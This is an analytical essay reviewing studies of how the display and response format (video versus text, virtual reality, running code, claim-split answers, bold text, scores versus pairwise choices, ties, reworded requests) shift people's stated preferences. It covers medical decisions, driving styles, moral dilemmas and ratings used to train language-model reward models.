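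When the researchers called six weeks later, 29% of the people they reached in the description-only group had changed their minds, compared with 6% in the video group. That makes a brief emotional reaction a less likely explanation, although a distressing image could also have a lasting effect.

Emotion may inform a choice rather than distort it. Someone deciding about life with dementia may need to know how it would feel to have it or to care for someone who does. But a viewer's distress is an imperfect guide to what the patient feels. Researchers could test the effect of a video's mood by making two videos with the same facts but different moods. If people learned the same amount from both but chose differently, the mood would be the likely cause.

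A later trial found a similar shift. According to *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) studied 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. One group heard a description, and the other also received a six-minute video and a checklist. In the description-only group, 41% chose life-prolonging care and 35% would forgo resuscitation, compared with 22% and 68% in the other group. Because of the checklist, the trial can't isolate the effect of the video. It is also not a fully independent replication, since El-Jawahri had interviewed patients for the dementia trial.

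These effects matter in practice because video is the most common technology in the aids covered by *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*. The trials suggest that if people see clips of robot near-collisions, a frightened child in a clip could affect their choice far more than the difference between 0.5 and 2 near-collisions per 100 trips.

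### Wanting a car that drives like you

Direct experience of a policy conveys even more than a video. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through simulated traffic. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles. One was a smoothed recording of the student's own driving, though the researchers didn't tell students it was theirs. The others were an aggressive style, a defensive style and another student's driving.

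On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). In each of the four traffic situations, 80% to 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own. One student complained that a car left more room than the student would have, although the car was reproducing that student's driving.

Someone who asked engineers for a car that "drives like me" could therefore mean a more cautious car than one that copied their actual driving. But Basu and colleagues did not ask people to describe the style they wanted and compare the descriptions with their later choices. The closest they came was a screening question, in which only one student identified as a conservative driver and most put themselves near the middle of the scale.

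The shift towards caution may also have nothing to do with format. Earlier research found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is driving, so becoming a passenger could have changed what the students wanted. The preference for caution was clear in only two of the four situations, and in another, people on average preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. The statistical test also treated ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be.

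A newer simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), again found that people misidentified their own driving. They generally rated it significantly lower than more passive styles. The finding that people are poor judges of their own driving style therefore seems fairly reliable, which is a reason to be wary of weights that engineers infer from what people say about themselves.

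### Moral dilemmas in text and virtual reality

Psychologists have compared text with moving scenes more directly in experiments on moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a person can save several others from a runaway trolley by pushing one man to his death. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard et al., 2016) found that 10% of people who read the dilemma said they would push him, while 63.3% of people who faced it in virtual reality did push him. The readers answered a hypothetical question and the virtual reality group performed an action, so the response format changed along with the display.

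Other comparisons of trolley dilemmas have found smaller differences in the same direction. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, lists an experiment in which 40 people faced the dilemmas in both formats. They sacrificed one person to save more in 95% of cases in virtual reality and 76% in text.

Emotion is an unreliable explanation for differences between answers to text and video. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* describes a comparison in which virtual scenes caused more bodily arousal than text. But in the experiments it reviews, people with higher arousal were more willing to sacrifice one person in one case and less willing in another. Text isn't a neutral baseline either, because answers to these dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording (*Goodness behind a wheel*).

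*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports the most useful comparison for choosing how vehicles should behave. Participants decided which of two obstacles a car should spare, such as a child or an elderly woman. Each person made some choices from a realistic driver's view and others from text with simple markers. The first experiment had 85 participants, half with a virtual reality headset and half at an ordinary screen. The second had 93, all with headsets, and varied the time available.

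Most choices were similar in both formats. Across the conditions, people spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. Deadlines of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for young people over old, as would happen if people made more mistakes, but deadlines of about four seconds seemed to have little effect.

The exception was the elderly, whom people valued more in the realistic scenes. The evidence for this was strong in the second experiment and inconclusive in the first. Sütfeld and colleagues offer two explanations. The word "elderly" may make age seem more important because it gives no other information about the person, in which case the format changed the stated tradeoff. Or people may have had trouble seeing that a figure was old, in which case the format changed only how accurately they recognized the elderly. Some participants reported needing longer to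 tell elderly figures from other adults in the realistic scenes. Asking everyone to estimate each figure's age would have helped show which explanation was right.

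## Presentation and answer format in ratings of language models

A language model is also a policy, because it determines how likely each next word is. Developers train many models on people's choices between answers. Raters can read both answers in full, so their job is easier than that of someone choosing a robot. Their ratings can still depend on the display format, the response format and the wording of the question, and studies often change two of these at once.

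### From a choice between answers to a reward

In the usual procedure, the language model writes two answers to a request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The standard logistic function converts the difference between two scores into the predicted share of raters who would choose each answer. If two answers score 2 and 1, for example, the predicted share for the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a simpler last step, in which the language model writes several answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

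Because each answer gets a single score, raters make a tradeoff when they choose between answers that differ in several ways. The rater guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favour factually correct answers and, if the user hasn't requested a format, better-formatted ones. Raters can't follow both rules when the correct answer is formatted worse.

Suppose answer P is correct but untidy, and answer Q is tidy but contains a mistake. If tidy formatting adds 1 to an answer's value and the mistake lowers it by $m$, P's value exceeds Q's by $m - 1$. If 60% of raters choose P, $m$ is about 1.41, and if 40% do, it is about 0.59. A format effect of 20 percentage points could therefore change whether the language model learns to put correctness or tidiness first.

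### Reading code and seeing it run

It is hard to judge a computer program by reading its code. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of two models that wrote code for a photo gallery website. Both pieces of code look reasonable, but only one produces a working, attractive grid of pictures.

BigCodeArena is a website that runs the code from two anonymous models and lets visitors try both programs before they vote. It reveals both results together so that voters don't favour the faster model. Zhuo and colleagues collected more than 14,000 conversations over five months and kept 4,731 votes. They dropped conversations in which no code had run, so the votes can't show how people would have judged the same programs from the code alone.

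Fifteen language models acted as judges and tried to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then from the code plus the results of running it, such as screenshots. They chose between A, B and a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| AI judge | Agreement with voters, code only | Agreement with voters, code and results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
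| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 AI judges agreed with voters more often when they had the results of running the code. This suggests that voters relied on what the programs did. For diagrams, where the result is a picture, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 55.0% to 71.8%, but for problem-solving it rose only from 52.0% to 57.9%. However, voters might have been able to reach the same verdicts by reading the code, while the AI judges needed the results to do so. Randomly assigning people to see only the code or to see it run would settle this.

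Running a program almost certainly helps people judge whether it works. It might also change the tradeoff they state, because a screenshot shows how the program looks but little about how easy its code is to maintain. The site already lets voters judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability and design separately. Researchers could add a code-only group to check whether appearance counts for more in the overall vote when people see the program run.

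### Breaking answers into claims

People who compare long answers may skim them and miss differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that uses a language model to split each answer into short claims. For example, a sentence about an actor who wrote and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and one about directing. The display fades claims that are less relevant to the user's question and links similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still open the full text.

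In the main experiment, 160 people judged five pairs of answers with this display and five with ordinary side-by-side text. With both displays, they chose which answer was more helpful, so the response format stayed the same. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also describes the final answer in DxHF as a binary choice. With the claims, 66.3% of choices matched the reference labels, compared with 61.6% with ordinary text (p = 0.029). Over five pairs, that difference amounts to about a quarter of an additional matching choice. People took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims.

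The reference labels came from earlier crowdworkers, who also make mistakes. If the labels are right 80% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent, people picked the better answer 69% of the time with ordinary text and 77% with claims, a larger gain than in the raw figures. But the mistakes may not be independent. If readers of ordinary text tend to believe the same confident-sounding errors as the crowdworkers did, a display that exposed those errors would reduce agreement with the labels.

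The improvement was 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out people who were completely certain (p = 0.006). But people stated their certainty after using each display, so the display may have affected who was left out. In a follow-up, 36 people used the full version, a version without the links, and a version without the fading, making 108 choices with each. The full version matched the labels 66.7% of the time, which was one more choice than the version without links (65.7%) and four more than the version without fading (about 63%). The follow-up therefore provides hardly any evidence about which feature helps.

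Agreement with labels also doesn't measure the tradeoff. Shi and colleagues say the display doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might not read the text as a whole. Raters who see P and Q as lists of claims may easily spot the mistake in Q but hardly notice that Q is tidier. More of them would then choose P, and the reward model would learn a higher value of $m$, even though raters cared no more about mistakes than before. Developers might welcome that, but users of the finished model will see its answers with formatting.

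### Bold text on the screen

How an answer's formatting looks depends on both the language model and the interface. A model typically puts asterisks around a word to make it bold, and the interface shows either bold letters or the asterisks. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* call for a tool that renders such formatting, which makes it easier to judge. Raters who saw the asterisks might reasonably prefer an answer without them.

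*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French website where people compare answers from different models. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. But answers with more bold text may also be better organised or more complete, so the bold text may not be the cause. Adjusting for formatting left the models' ratings almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.985), though some models changed rank.

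An experiment can avoid this problem by adding formatting to an answer without changing what it says. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but reversed the ranking once A had bold text or lists. These are only illustrations with an old model, so they don't show how often this happens or whether people respond in the same way. To test this cleanly with human raters, researchers could show the same pairs to two groups, with the formatting rendered for one and removed for the other.

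A preference for formatting on a screen may also not apply to spoken answers. A voice assistant can't use bold text, and a table that helps on a page can be tedious to hear. If raters only read the answers, developers shouldn't assume that the learned value of formatting applies to people who listen to them.

### Scores against choices

Unlike choices between answers, scores show how good each answer is. But many people would find it easier to choose between two poems than to decide whether one deserves a 5 or a 6.

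Bansal and colleagues asked people to score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare the same answers in pairs. They converted the scores into choices, counting an answer scored 5 as preferred to one scored 4. The two formats gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons, and in 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons when GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks.

Many of the disagreements in these figures may involve tied scores rather than reversed preferences. Suppose someone thinks one answer deserves 6.4 and another 5.6. Both round to 6, but the person would choose the first answer in a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues count this as a disagreement. Such ties are likely in their data because about 80% of the scores were above 4.

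In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), the human raters all compared the same pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. If the same proportion held for Bansal's data, only about a fifth of all pairs would be outright reversals. This is a rough guess, because the 63% comes from disagreements between people, not between response formats.

People also disagree when the response format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others and found only 62.7% agreement, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. They also found that people saw the answers as closer in quality when scores and choices disagreed, as we would expect if much of the disagreement is noise.

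Some evidence suggests that the tradeoff changes too. In examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave higher scores to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared the same answers directly. This resembles the highway safety experiment, in which people gave lives more weight when choosing than when filling in a missing figure. But a mistake is also easier to notice when the other answer contradicts it, so direct comparison may have helped people spot errors rather than made them value accuracy more.

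The display probably contributes to this, because raters normally score one answer at a time but have to see both to choose between them. To isolate the effect of the response format, a study could show everyone both answers, then ask one group to score each answer and another to choose between them.

The response format can also affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues built one system from GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another from its scores, and people then compared or scored the systems' answers. The figures are improvements in win rate over the original model, in percentage points:

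| How people judged the answers | System built from choices | System built from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Scores | 4 | 5 |

A developer would conclude that choices are much better training data than scores if they asked people for choices, but would see little difference if they asked for scores.

Later work suggests that the problem arises partly because people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people who judged aesthetics agreed more closely with the group when they compared pairs (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). Some gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and others 81%. Two such people could rank everything identically and still give very different scores.

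*EuroExec* (2026) is more informative about individuals, because the same evaluators ranked answers, scored them on a rubric and filled in a checklist. The three rankings were positively correlated, more strongly within one person than between people, so the evaluators' opinions carried over at least partly from one response format to another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread inconsistency between AI judges' scores and their comparisons. Human comparisons were also inconsistent, particularly on the paper's harder pairs.

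*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes 25 scores for each of 750 answers, as well as pairwise comparisons. With data like these, researchers could estimate the noise in each response format more precisely, then check whether scores and choices differ by more than noise would produce.

### Six ways to answer

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six response formats in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 but did not publish until October 2026. Participants guided a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. They judged its proposals in each round, and after four rounds the program began using their answers to make new proposals. From then on, participants could stop when they were satisfied. The task lasted at most 20 rounds.

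The six formats were:

- a score for one option
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- a score for each of several options
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking on a labelled scale, which also shows how good each option is.

Every format had an "I don't know" option. The researchers collected data from 635 people and kept 360 after quality checks, 30 for each format in each task. People who scored one option at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two or scored several. People who judged several options took longer on each round.

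In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties used "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could rank options equally. Some of them were probably indifferent rather than unsure and had no other way to say so.

This matters because learners often discard ties, as Bansal's reward model and Ou's ranking programs did. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 clearly prefer the correct answer P, 20 clearly prefer the tidy answer Q, and 40 barely care. If everyone must choose and the indifferent raters split evenly, 60% choose P and $m$ is 1.41. If the indifferent raters can call a tie and the learner drops the ties, 67% of the remaining raters choose P and $m$ rises to 1.69. The response format has changed the learned tradeoff without any change in the raters' preferences.

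The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the response format, because the algorithm that generated new proposals and the number of options on the screen also varied between formats. The three ranking formats shared an algorithm, so comparisons among them are the cleanest.

The summary task also involved a tradeoff, because participants had to make the text as short as possible while preserving its meaning. Summary length differed between the ranking without ties and the labelled scale (p = 0.027), but the summaries' overlap with a human-written one did not differ significantly. People may therefore have balanced brevity and detail differently in the two formats. However, Ou and colleagues made 25 comparisons of this kind in the summary task, and three fell below the 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected to by chance.

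Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale and conclude that it produced higher utility (their estimate of how much people liked the results) than every other format in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photographs, but for summaries the labelled scale did not differ significantly from the other two ranking formats (p = 0.78 and 0.39).

### Rewording a request

Researchers can reword the question that raters answer or the material they judge. The experiments on the van's route changed only the question. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) mostly studied reworded material.

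They reanalysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of both requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
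| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, but the average barely moved. A reward model trained on many raters would treat most of these changes as noise. The average changed much only for the reactor, and those two requests may not seem equivalent to a person without nuclear training. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which sounds less worrying. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

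Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to score two pairs of equivalent requests. The average shift was 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, and it was significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. Yet only two people (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the average could reach 17.7 only if those two people changed their scores a great deal and most of the others moved in the same direction.

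The survey is too small to show how common such shifts are. It also provides little evidence about the effect of rewording the question itself. In one example from the survey materials, the question is how much people "like" or "prefer" the same answer, but the reported shifts are for reworded requests.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests. This result doesn't come from rewording. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

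$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of the person's scores, drawn at random}}$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but stable preferences can also produce that ratio when requests on the same theme differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose somebody scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from trivial to dangerous, and would give the same scores next month. If this person's other scores are equally spread out, the ratio will be about 1.

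Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with leniency. The gap could also arise because themes full of extremely harmful requests produce scores that are both high and similar. In the study's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation in the ratio as differences between raters.

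Some labels will also flip whenever the group of raters changes. In simulations with five raters per request, 17 labels flipped with only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips to expect by chance.

### Whether unstable ratings are preferences

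Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect real preferences, because some people answer without having an opinion and others construct one on the spot, as Slovic described. The better evidence comes from people who rated the same item more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference. That percentage applies only to the inconsistent cases, not to all ratings. A person might also have had a reason to score the same reply differently if the rest of the conversation was different.

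They concede that people's judgments of clear differences in quality are probably stable, and they are mainly concerned with ambiguous or value-laden questions. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. These concessions make their claim much narrower, and the evidence supports it better.

Agreement between raters varies widely from task to task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers with an average correlation of 0.967 between raters. In *EuroExec*, the correlation was 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 for the checklist. Near-perfect agreement does not rule out a format effect, because raters who see the same display can make the same mistake, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

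Clear differences between answers may also become rarer as language models improve. If both answers are correct, raters have to choose based on tone, length or formatting. Their preferences about these may be weaker, and the way the comparison is presented and answered may matter more.

Developers can check for this cheaply by giving people some pairs twice and showing half of the repeats in a different display. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If people changed 20% of their choices when the display stayed the same and 30% when it changed, the extra 10 points would be an estimate of the display's effect. If most of the extra changes were from tidy answers to correct ones, the new display would also change the tradeoff a reward model learns.
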